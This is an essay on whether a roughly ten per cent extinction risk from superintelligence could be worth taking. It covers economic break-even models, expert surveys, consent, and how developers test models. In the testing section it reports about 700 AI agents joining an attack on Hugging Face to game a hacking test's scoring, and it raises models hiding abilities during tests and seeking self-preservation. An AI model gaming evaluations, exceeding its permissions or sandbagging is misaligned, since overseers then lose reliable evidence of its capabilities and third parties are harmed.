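Jones's second model is closer to the choice in dispute. The planner either adopts AI permanently or never does, and adoption carries a single immediate risk of killing everyone. The break-even risk is

1 − (welfare without AI)/(welfare with AI).

This example uses a risk-aversion parameter of 2 and reduces the weight on later years by 2 per cent a year, half for discounting and half because people die. An endless future then counts as much as 50 years at full weight, which would be worth 350 units if everyone lived at the ceiling of 7 units a year. People start below the ceiling and approach it as they get richer. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year without AI, the total shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 units, leaving 325. If AI raises growth to 10 per cent, the shortfall is only 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3 units, leaving 341.7. The break-even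 risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 per cent.

The table gives Jones's break-even risks for three curves and three versions of what AI might bring.

| Risk-aversion parameter | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In his slides, Jones summarized the first column as "2% or less" for parameters of both 2 and 3, which is right for 3 but too low for 2.

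Infinite consumption barely changes the result in the lower two rows, because utility there has a ceiling and Americans are already close to it. If utility is exactly logarithmic, it has no ceiling, and the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite wealth. Jones finds this "unappealing", and most economists who work on such problems also prefer utility curves with a ceiling.

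The tolerable risk rises again if AI lengthens lives. If AI halves the death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5, the future is worth 67 years at full weight instead of 50. That alone would justify a risk of 1 − 50/67, or 25 per cent. Faster growth adds only a few points because extra money, unlike extra years, raises utility only up to a limit. The planner treats a death from cancer and a death caused by AI as equally bad, so the deaths AI prevents can offset the deaths it risks.

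At a 10 per cent risk, the result therefore depends mainly on how much AI improves medicine. A planner with a parameter of 2 or 3 would refuse AI if it brought only 10 per cent growth, but would accept it if it also cut the death rate by about 11 per cent (for 2) or 16 per cent (for 3). Bostrom has much larger improvements in mind. However, Jones assumes that the death rate would stay at 1 per cent for ever without AI. If ordinary medical research would lower it anyway, AI would have to do correspondingly more. His planner also cannot wait, though he says that it may be best to delay for as long as the risk can still be reduced.

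The planner in this model need not care about future generations, because the result depends only on the discount rate minus the birth rate. A planner who discounts at 1 per cent and ignores everyone born later gets the same figures as one who discounts at 2 per cent and counts births at a steady 1 per cent a year.

#### Rich and poor

A model with a single planner also leaves out disagreements between people. Jones points out that growth is worth more to the poor, who should be willing to take larger gambles for it. The size of the effect can be calculated for a parameter of 2 and no medical benefits. Someone who consumes half as much as the average American breaks even at a risk of 10 per cent, and someone who consumes a quarter as much breaks even at 21 per cent. Someone who consumes twice as much should refuse any risk above 2.4 per cent.

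These figures assume that AI would make everyone richer at the same rate. If the gains went mostly to people who were already rich, the poor would have no reason to accept more risk than anyone else. It is odd that the people closest to the decision, who are mostly very rich, are so willing to take the risk. Jones wonders in his slides whether entrepreneurs are simply not very risk averse.

In the model, a ten per cent chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse. Giving extinction extra weight would lower every figure in the table.

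### A planner who tolerates almost nothing

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe a much more cautious planner. In their model, growth becomes explosive only when AI takes over the important decisions, because slow human decision-making would otherwise hold the economy back. Everyone dies at once if the AI's goals are wrong from the start, or later if its goals are right at first but nobody can correct them when circumstances change.

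In their preferred example, the planner discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, has a risk-aversion parameter of 1.5 and expects AI to raise growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent. This planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 per cent. The limit falls to about one in 87,000 with a parameter of 2 and rises to 45 per cent with logarithmic utility. The planner would accept certain extinction at a later date only if it were at least 196 years away, or 42 years with logarithmic utility.

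These limits are far apart mainly because of where the utility curve starts. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a bare subsistence level, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. With a parameter of 1.5, people would already have more than 99 per cent of the highest utility that wealth could give them, so extra wealth from AI could add almost nothing. A year of life would also be worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with the six that Jones takes from American safety policy. Using Jones's figure in their formula, with everything else unchanged, raises the limit from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent.

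Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would reject AI unless it was almost completely safe. That conclusion is much less secure than their wide range of growth and discount rates suggests, because all their calculations start from the same point on the curve. A limit of 16 per cent would permit the ten per cent gamble, even without counting any medical benefits.

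### Paying to lower the risk

If a society could lower the risk by spending money, it would not have to choose between accepting the risk and doing without AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He begins with Covid-19, a disease that would kill about 0.3 per cent of people. In response, the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP through reduced economic activity. This shows that societies make large sacrifices to avoid small chances of death, though Jones doesn't claim that the amount was right.

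Preventing an American death is worth about $10 million by official standards, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than GDP per person of about $85,000. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best plan is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP each year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent.

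This figure covers only people alive today. If the planner also counts one future generation as large as the present one, the best level of spending rises to 29.5 per cent of GDP.

Nobody knows how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk, and Jones's figures for this are assumptions. He therefore ran the model 10 million times with different values, including risks from 0 to 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. In the main example, making the spending five times less effective would reduce the best amount to zero.

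Growiec and Prettner get even larger figures. With logarithmic utility, their planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a ten per cent risk of immediate extinction. This is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds because, with growth of 30 per cent a year, people would be as rich after seven years as they would have been at the start without the sacrifice. The figure also assumes that the money would make AI perfectly safe, so it is little help in deciding what a government should spend now on research that might fail.

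The case for spending more than today does not depend on such large numbers. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that worldwide spending on reducing catastrophic AI risk was around $50 million in 2020. Spending has surely grown a great deal since then, but it would have had to grow several thousandfold to reach Jones's one per cent of American GDP, which is nearly $300 billion a year. So even someone who thinks the benefits of AI justify the risk has a strong reason to object to how little its developers and governments spend on reducing it.

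### Counting future people

On the impersonal view, which also counts people who may never come to exist, the loss from extinction is much greater than the lives of those it kills. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered the possibility that advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the reachable universe. Each year of delay would prevent some of those lives, but Bostrom argued that utilitarians should still put safety before speed, because improving the chance of reaching that future matters far more than reaching it sooner.

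Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years after building superintelligence, and each of those years would be equally valuable. A ten-year delay would lose at most ten of them. If the delay lowered the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 9, it would save an expected 1 per cent of the future, or ten million years, which is about a million times as much as it lost.

At present rates, about 620 million people would die during those ten years. The calculation gives each of them the same weight as anyone else, but they are so few compared with everyone who would live over a billion years that their deaths hardly affect the result. Many people will find that hard to accept. Bostrom's more recent calculation does the reverse, giving those deaths heavy weight and later generations none.

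The impersonal case for caution depends on the delay making AI safer and eventually ending. A pause that cut the risk from ten per cent to five but had a six per cent chance of becoming permanent would lower the chance of safely reaching superintelligence from 90 per cent to about 89. If a world without superintelligence were worth little by comparison, such a pause would do more harm than good.

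For the same reason, the impersonal view may strongly favour building superintelligence over never building it. If the future would be a hundred times as valuable with it, the break-even risk is 99 per cent. Jones found something similar when he had his planner discount later years less. With a parameter of 2 and infinite consumption, the tolerable risk fell from 7 per cent to 3 if AI did nothing for health. But if AI halved the death rate, the tolerable risk rose from 30 per cent to 91, because longer lives would then benefit a vast number of future people. These figures assume that the planner must build AI now or never, and a planner who could wait for a safer launch would have no reason to accept a risk near 91 per cent.

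Discounting can undo the argument for delay altogether. At a rate of 3 per cent a year, everything more than a century away has only about 5 per cent of the total weight. If nearly all the value of the future came from superintelligence, a ten-year delay would reduce that value by about a quarter, and lowering the risk by one percentage point would not come close to making up for that. Economists often use such rates to describe how people trade present benefits against later ones. Many philosophers reply that somebody's suffering matters no less because it happens in the year 3000. Anyone who agrees and counts future people equally has a powerful reason to prefer a safer launch to an early one.

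### Extinction from other causes

The comparison so far assumes that a world that waits faces no other dangers. Superintelligence might help prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics or an asteroid impact, in which case delaying it would prolong the risk of extinction from those causes. Launching might then be the safer choice even for someone who cares only about humanity's survival.

Whether this argument succeeds depends on the size of the risks. Let a be the chance that launching AI kills everyone, and b the chance that something else would if AI were never launched. If AI removed all the other risks, launching it would improve humanity's chances of survival whenever a was smaller than b. If AI only halved them, a ten per cent risk from AI would be worth taking only if b was above about 18 per cent.

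Growiec and Prettner report two sets of estimates. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at about one in six, with about 10 percentage points from AI and around 7 from everything else. In March 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the total at about 5 per cent, with about 2 points from causes other than AI. On either estimate, building AI that had a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction would lower humanity's chance of reaching 2100, even if success removed every other danger.

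A two per cent gamble is a closer case. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson gave two per cent as his Faust parameter, the risk he would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. On Ord's figures, AI would offset a two per cent risk to survival if it removed a little over a quarter of the other dangers. On the Metaculus figures, it would have to remove all of them to offset that risk, so most of the justification would have to come from knowledge, health or wealth.

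Aaronson's tolerance for risk is easy to confuse with his forecast, because he once also gave a probability of about two per cent that a misaligned AI would destroy humanity by pursuing some pointless goal. In *On being wrong about AI*, he joked that he got this figure by taking the geometric mean of 50 per cent, which some of his friends considered sane, and 0.1 per cent, which the rest did. He thinks a catastrophe in which AI plays some part is much more likely.

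Small yearly risks add up over many centuries. If other causes carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction each year, humanity would probably not last a thousand years, and taking a ten per cent risk of extinction to end those dangers would be much better than never building superintelligence. A delay is different because, as in Binder's rule for when to launch, only the risks during the delay count against it. A risk of seven percentage points by 2100 is roughly 0.1 points a year. While the risk from AI stands at ten per cent, waiting another year is therefore worthwhile as long as safety research lowers that risk by more than about 0.1 points, or one-hundredth of its level, which is a very low threshold.

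Growiec and Prettner doubt that AI would make the world safer from other threats. AI could also help someone design a deadly pathogen or push a crisis between nuclear powers towards war. They argue that the risk from badly aligned AI is several orders of magnitude greater than the other risks it might remove. That is plausible for asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord's figures put AI only slightly ahead of all other causes combined. The argument from other risks still fails at ten per cent, because AI would be the larger danger over this century.

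### Very small probabilities

If 10<sup>16</sup> people might live in the future, a one-in-a-trillion chance of ensuring that they do is worth 10,000 lives in expectation. Someone who trusted this calculation would let 9,000 people die for an attempt that would almost certainly achieve nothing. If the estimated future population were larger, even smaller probabilities would justify the same sacrifice. Many people therefore distrust the case for protecting the far future, which uses the same kind of arithmetic.

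The case for waiting holds even if humanity's future is quite short, without space colonies or trillions of descendants. If humanity had a billion years ahead, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile on the impersonal view even if it lowered the risk of extinction by only one part in 100 million, though a sceptic may reasonably refuse to act on such a small change. But cutting the risk from ten per cent to five is a much larger change. It would justify the same delay as long as humanity had more than about 200 good years ahead, because losing ten years out of 200 is a 5 per cent loss, which the five-point reduction in risk would offset.

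The objection is stronger against claims about what a single company or campaign can achieve. A company might announce a six-month pause that lowers the risk to humanity by one in a million. With 10<sup>16</sup> future people, the pause would save 10 billion lives in expectation, more than everyone alive today. The same arithmetic could justify almost anything the company did in the name of safety, including racing ahead of less careful rivals. Someone who distrusts such claims can still support an agreement between governments that would lower the risk by several percentage points.

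## Whether the probability estimates can support the decision

The calculations so far start from a probability of extinction and show what would follow if it were right. Nobody has measured that probability. The figures people quote are opinions that AI researchers gave in surveys or public statements.

### The surveys

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in California that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.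 The answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent even without the highest and lowest twentieth, as Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median estimate had doubled to 10 per cent and the mean had risen to 18.3 per cent, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave an estimate of at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* quotes figures in which a quarter gave 1 per cent or less.

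An expected-value calculation needs the mean of the researchers' answers, though news reports usually lead with the median. If each researcher is equally likely to be right, the chance of catastrophe is the mean, 18 per cent, rather than the median, 10 per cent. The mean is also more sensitive to careless answers. On another question in the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues received so many answers of exactly 0 or 100 per cent that they suspected some people had misunderstood the question.

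Neither figure can be used directly in Bostrom's or Jones's models, which require the probability that a launch kills everyone. The survey question also covers outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered, and this version sets no time limit.

#### Who answered

For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano considered what would follow if worried researchers had been three times as likely to answer the 2023 survey. The share who gave at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would then fall from about 40 per cent to about 20. The same correction would roughly halve the share in the latest survey, from 51 per cent to about 26, which would still be about a quarter of the field.

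The sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences where AI Impacts finds respondents. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published.

A different audience can give a very different answer. Organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked attendees an adapted version of the 2023 question before the event began, and the average answer was 50.5 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend and partly to changes in the question, which specified "unimpeded" AI development.

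#### What the question was

In the 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking about extinction in this way encourages people to take it seriously.

Wording matters even more for questions about timing. Grace and colleagues found that researchers expected an even chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers put the even chance of machines being able to take over every occupation at 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. Nobody has explained the gap, which was still 56 years in the latest survey. If rewording a question can move a forecast by half a century, the difference between a 5 and a 10 per cent chance of extinction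 is too small to rely on heavily.

Some double-digit estimates are for disasters much smaller than extinction, so they are weak evidence of how likely extinction is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody did more to prevent them. In that study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a $100 billion financial loss. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050.

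### What named researchers say

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than ten per cent within a decade prompted others to give theirs. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that ten per cent was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at ten per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

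Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50 per cent with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years, assuming governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes both estimates and notes that they rest on different assumptions. Williams's figure is more alarming, but someone who expected governments to act could accept it and still think the overall risk quite low.

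Nanda and Irving were speaking in a series of interviews with twelve current and former staff of the leading companies. The organisers admit that the twelve are not representative, because they recruited through their own contacts and many of those who agreed work on safety (SMARTmania, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). One of the twelve, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her too, because an AI company pays her.

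Company heads have been less specific. Dario Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent dates from 2023. Häggström recalls that in the same year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the worst case "lights out for all of us", which describes an outcome but not its likelihood.

Other scientists' estimates are far above or far below ten per cent. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, believes the probability is effectively zero (Field 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). In a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors gave 60 to 80 per cent for extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. Some respondents thought the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and others thought too little was known to give a figure (Omni, *Forskare är splittrade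 kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*).

In September, Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). By November he thought there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) notes that such a short timescale is unusual even among people who fear extinction.

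The number of people who say "about ten per cent" is weak evidence that the figure is right, because they may have picked it up from one another. Kauk asked 241 AI language models the 2023 survey question and got a median of 10.0 per cent, with far less disagreement than among researchers. About a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasts, and Kauk concludes that the models were probably repeating what people had written. Researchers may be doing the same, since they read the same surveys.

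### A judgement without a track record

An insurer can base a one-in-a-thousand chance of a house fire on records of many thousands of houses. Anyone can test a weather forecaster's 30 per cent forecasts by checking whether it rained on about 30 per cent of those days. Neither method works for extinction by AI, which has never happened and would leave nobody to check the forecasts. A P(doom) is therefore a degree of belief, meaning how strongly someone expects an event given what they know. Grace and colleagues add that their respondents are experts in building AI, which may not make them good at forecasting.

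These beliefs depend heavily on how people picture advanced AI. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. One cluster tended to think that AI systems will remain tools that have no goals of their own and that people can always switch off. The other expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Only 21 per cent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least worried were also the least familiar with safety research, perhaps because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely to learn the arguments.

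In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen compares the dispute to early climate science. In the first years of the twentieth century, Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström disagreed about whether carbon dioxide could warm the planet because each trusted a different simplified model. Scientists developed satisfactory models only in the 1950s and 1960s. Nielsen argues that research on superintelligence still relies on simplified models, and that better ones may be harder to develop than they were for climate, since nobody can predict in detail what a much more intelligent system would do.

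### Whether a bad estimate can justify a gamble

Some people conclude that these figures cannot justify building superintelligence. An expected value is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it, and multiplying a guess by 8 billion lives does not make the guess more reliable. Similarly, most people would not let an engineer open a bridge just because he felt about 90 per cent sure that it would hold.

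Sceptics about extinction use the same premise to reach the opposite conclusion. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof and that predictions of doom are not (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). On this view, a guess that the chance of extinction is ten per cent is not a reason to stop building advanced AI.

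Both arguments leave out the fact that somebody still has to decide whether to build AI. In one of Jones's examples, where AI brings faster growth but no medical benefits, the break-even risk is 4.9 per cent. A society in that position that builds AI is betting that the risk is lower, and refusing is the opposite bet. Society makes this bet even if nobody estimates the risk, but without an estimate the bet is harder to examine.

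This reply is correct, but it does not make a poor estimate good enough to act on. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe an untested drug also has to rely on some view of its dangers, yet she should usually wait for a trial. Ignorance is a reason to prefer options that let people learn more before they commit.

Suppose the break-even risk is 20 per cent, and the true risk is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 30. The average is 16 per cent, so launching now beats never launching. If research could establish which figure was right, a planner could launch only if the risk was 2 per cent, which would reduce the overall chance of extinction from 16 per cent to 1. The planner would give up the benefits only where they were not worth the risk. Waiting for the research has drawbacks, and the research may settle nothing. But wide disagreement among experts makes waiting more valuable, and a planner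 who looks only at the average will overlook that value.

Whether the chance of extinction is 2 per cent or 17 per cent matters to the decision to launch when the break-even risk lies between the two, as it does in several of Jones's examples. A reader of Hanania suggests that the exact number hardly matters, because both call for reducing the risk a great deal, and that is true of spending on safety research.

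### Small risks taken repeatedly

Even a developer who estimates every risk correctly can contribute to a disaster by judging each release separately. If each release carries a risk p and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of n releases causes extinction is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

A 2 per cent risk per release compounds to 51 per cent over 35 releases. To keep the total at 2 per cent, each release, whichever company made it, could carry a risk of no more than about one in 1,700.

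Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the usual safety methods have a hidden flaw. If they do, each release carries a 20 per cent risk, and if they don't, every release is harmless. The first release still carries a 2 per cent risk, but the total risk over 35 releases is only about 10 per cent, because there is a 90 per cent chance that the flaw doesn't exist.

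In this example, ten harmless releases would also be evidence of safety, lowering the chance of a hidden flaw from 10 per cent to about 1. People often reason this way about AI, pointing out that earlier warnings came to nothing. The inference is sound only if later systems resemble earlier ones. Häggström thinks past models did no catastrophic harm mostly because they were not capable enough, and if so, their record is weak evidence about a superintelligence.

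### Several developers deciding separately

Another problem arises when several developers can each launch without the others' agreement. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named it the unilateralist's curse. Each developer judges honestly whether a launch would do more good than harm, but each makes some error, and one overoptimistic developer is enough to cause a launch.

Suppose a launch would in fact be harmful, by an amount equal to one standard deviation of the developers' errors. A single developer would then mistakenly think it beneficial about 16 per cent of the time. With five developers whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is

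1 − 0.84<sup>5</sup> ≈ 58 per cent.

Nobody in this example is greedy or reckless. The danger comes from a rule under which the most optimistic judgement decides for everyone.

If a launch needed the approval of three of the five, the chance of a harmful launch would drop from 58 per cent to about 3. About 97 per cent of the time, a majority would still approve a launch that was as beneficial as this one is harmful. Requiring all five to agree would prevent nearly every harmful launch, but it would block 58 per cent of the good ones.

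Real developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, so their errors are not independent. That reduces the 58 per cent, but it also makes a majority vote a weaker safeguard, because when one company is wrong the others probably are too. Their founders may also be unusually optimistic about their own judgement. According to Häggström, people started OpenAI partly because they distrusted DeepMind, and later started Anthropic and xAI because they distrusted OpenAI. A company that knows about the curse should treat its rivals' reluctance to launch as evidence that it has made a mistake, but in a race it is more likely to treat that reluctance as an opportunity.

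### The Trinity test

A small group of people has already made a decision that some of them feared might end life on Earth. In 1945 the Manhattan Project was preparing to test the first atomic bomb in New Mexico. Physicists had wondered whether the explosion might start a chain reaction that set fire to the whole atmosphere. Most thought it would not, but because so much was at stake, three of them, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, examined the problem more closely. They calculated that the burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusing nitrogen nuclei could supply it, so the fire would go out.

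They did not claim to have proved it. In the last sentence of their report, which Häggström quotes, they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The report is dated 1946, so they were still recommending more work a year after the Trinity test. The leaders of the secret wartime project had decided to go ahead without asking the public, who knew nothing of the bomb or the calculation.

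The Trinity test did not ignite the atmosphere, and physicists now know that it could not have. This does not settle whether the decision to go ahead was right, because the people who made it did not know ignition was impossible. They did have a calculation that pointed clearly towards safety, based on well-understood physics that other physicists could check. Nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence, and some of the people building it put the danger at ten per cent or more. The Trinity test is therefore a poor precedent for proceeding with AI, even if the physicists were right to go ahead.

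Häggström sees a similarity between the 1946 report and OpenAI's account of GPT-4, which it released in 2023. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources without human help, and that further research was needed. The stakes were lower, since few people thought GPT-4 could end the world, but OpenAI too went ahead with the release before that research was complete.

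### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is this poor, the decision may depend on whether critics must show that superintelligence is dangerous before development stops, or developers must show that it is safe before development continues. Häggström thinks developers should have to show, before release, that the risk is small.

Critics of advanced AI can ask for good evidence that the risk is below a stated level. Häggström does not ask for zero risk, and nobody can prove that a new technology is completely safe. Electricity, vaccines and aircraft would all have failed that test. Those who oppose the demand for evidence can fairly ask the critics to explain how a catastrophe would happen. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that an AI system trying to make a deadly virus would probably fail because the work involves so many exacting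 practical steps.

Nielsen answers such objections by describing how the obstacles might shrink. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s, and a historian he cites says police found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill over four million people. The cult failed largely because it lacked competence, which a superintelligence could supply. This danger would remain even if developers learned to make AI perfectly obedient, because some people would give it terrible orders. To show that the risk is small, a developer would therefore have to address misuse as well as loss of control.

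The strongest reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they have the evidence. In November 2026 the research group METR published a report on how fast AI was progressing at Anthropic, where four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks. They concluded that progress was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic removed the most important data from the published version, on the grounds that competitors could use it. Outsiders could not prove that such a company was dangerous if it decided which evidence they saw. Commercial secrecy may be a good reason not to publish, but a company could still show the data to an independent inspector it did not choose.

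Developers rely mainly on testing their models for dangerous abilities. In the first version of OpenAI's framework, testers rated a model on hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting autonomously, and the highest of the four ratings determined whether OpenAI could release it. Such tests can reveal that a model is dangerous, but a test that finds no danger is much harder to interpret. Häggström notes that testers cannot try every situation a model will meet, and that people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A capable model might also hide its abilities during a test. Nor does testing protect the testers, who have to run the model before they know whether it is safe.

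The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face illustrates the last two problems. According to SMARTmania, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined it, mainly to find out how their hacking test was scored so that they could game the scoring. The test revealed a dangerous ability, but only because the agents used that ability on another company.

Even with an honest model, a clean test record is limited evidence of safety. If a system passes 300 independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about one time in a hundred, but only in situations like those in the trials. No one can stage a realistic trial of a superintelligence with the power to take over the world. Current tests can therefore give a good reason to stop a launch, but they cannot show that the risk of extinction is below one per cent, or even below ten.

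## Consent to a risk imposed on everyone

Suppose researchers established that the risk of extinction was exactly ten per cent and that the expected benefits outweighed it. Many people would still object that nobody had asked them. Their argument has three premises:

1. Exposing someone to a serious risk of death without their consent wrongs them, unless there is a justification they could accept.
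2. Building superintelligence exposes everyone to a serious risk of death.
3. Most people have not consented to this risk, and there is no justification that they could all accept.

If all three are true, building superintelligence wrongs people even if it turns out well. Someone who thinks AI is harmless can deny the second premise, but Hubinger and others who put the risk at ten per cent cannot. They also cannot plausibly claim to have obtained consent. Häggström remarks that Sam Altman has asked "very few or perhaps none" of the eight billion people concerned. The dispute is therefore mainly about what could justify such a risk to people who have not agreed to it.

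### The taxi driver and the surgeon

Häggström compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening bridge. The driver asks his passengers first, which the head of the company doesn't do with the people put at risk. The passengers also know the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate for AI, and the driver risks four lives instead of eight billion. Häggström thinks all three differences give the company an even stronger duty to hold back.

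The example is easy to judge partly because the driver would save only five minutes. Superintelligence might save lives, so a fairer version would include a passenger having a heart attack who will die unless he reaches hospital soon. Jumping the bridge might then be reasonable, and the sick man would probably agree to it. But the driver should still ask the other passengers, and if they refused, it would be hard to defend jumping anyway on the grounds that the odds looked good.

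An expected-value calculation leaves this out. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that people who judge actions by expected utility draw no moral distinction between exposing themselves to a danger for some advantage and exposing someone else to it. On that approach, a man who jumps the bridge with three unwilling passengers differs from one who jumps it alone only in the number of lives at stake.

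Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery has the same gap. Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", which suggests to him "a shockingly elitist mindset". The charge of elitism is unfair, since Bostrom denies that his analysis implies any policy. But the omission matters because the heart patient in Bostrom's comparison decides for himself whether to have the operation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, medicine gave up the assumption that "doctor knows best" over the twentieth century and put patients in charge of their own care. A developer of superintelligence would be like a surgeon operating on everyone at once, including healthy children and people who had refused. The developer would share the risk, but would also become extremely rich if the operation succeeded.

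Launching a superintelligence may be more like an experiment than like surgery, since nobody has ever done it. After the Nazi experiments on prisoners, the Nuremberg Code made the voluntary consent of the human subject "absolutely essential". Doctors may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without consent, but humanity can be asked whether it accepts the risk.

### Everyday risks and the veto

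A strict rule against imposing risks without consent would forbid most of ordinary life. Every driver endangers pedestrians, doctors give children too young to consent vaccines that very occasionally kill, and aircraft sometimes crash on people who never fly. Philosophers were slow to deal with such cases because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains, they tended to judge actions whose results were known and leave uncertainty to decision theory. That division fails here because whether a risk wrongs someone can depend on who imposes it, who bears it and whether they agreed, as well as on how likely the harm is.

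The first premise avoids the worst of this difficulty by covering only serious risks. Häggström says he would not object to a traffic manoeuvre with a 10<sup>−30</sup> chance of killing him. Nobody has found a sharp line between trivial and serious risks, but a ten per cent risk is well above any plausible line. An American's lifetime chance of dying on the roads is about one per cent.

Limiting the rule to serious risks doesn't solve the problem of vetoes. If one person in a million refused superintelligence, 8,000 people could each stop it. A patient who refuses an operation doesn't prevent anyone else from having one, but nobody can opt out of a dam, a power station or a superintelligence that others build. Häggström takes this problem from the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Giving everyone a veto would stop the technological progress that made the world rich, but without vetoes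 people would lose "the right to opt out", and Hansson thinks it would then be wrong to speak of informed consent.

Hansson also objects that asking for consent presents people with a finished plan to accept or refuse, when they should also have a say in what the alternatives are. This objection applies particularly well to AI. Someone asked to choose between superintelligence now and no superintelligence ever might prefer a slower programme, or AI systems built only for medicine, so her answer would reveal little about what she wanted.

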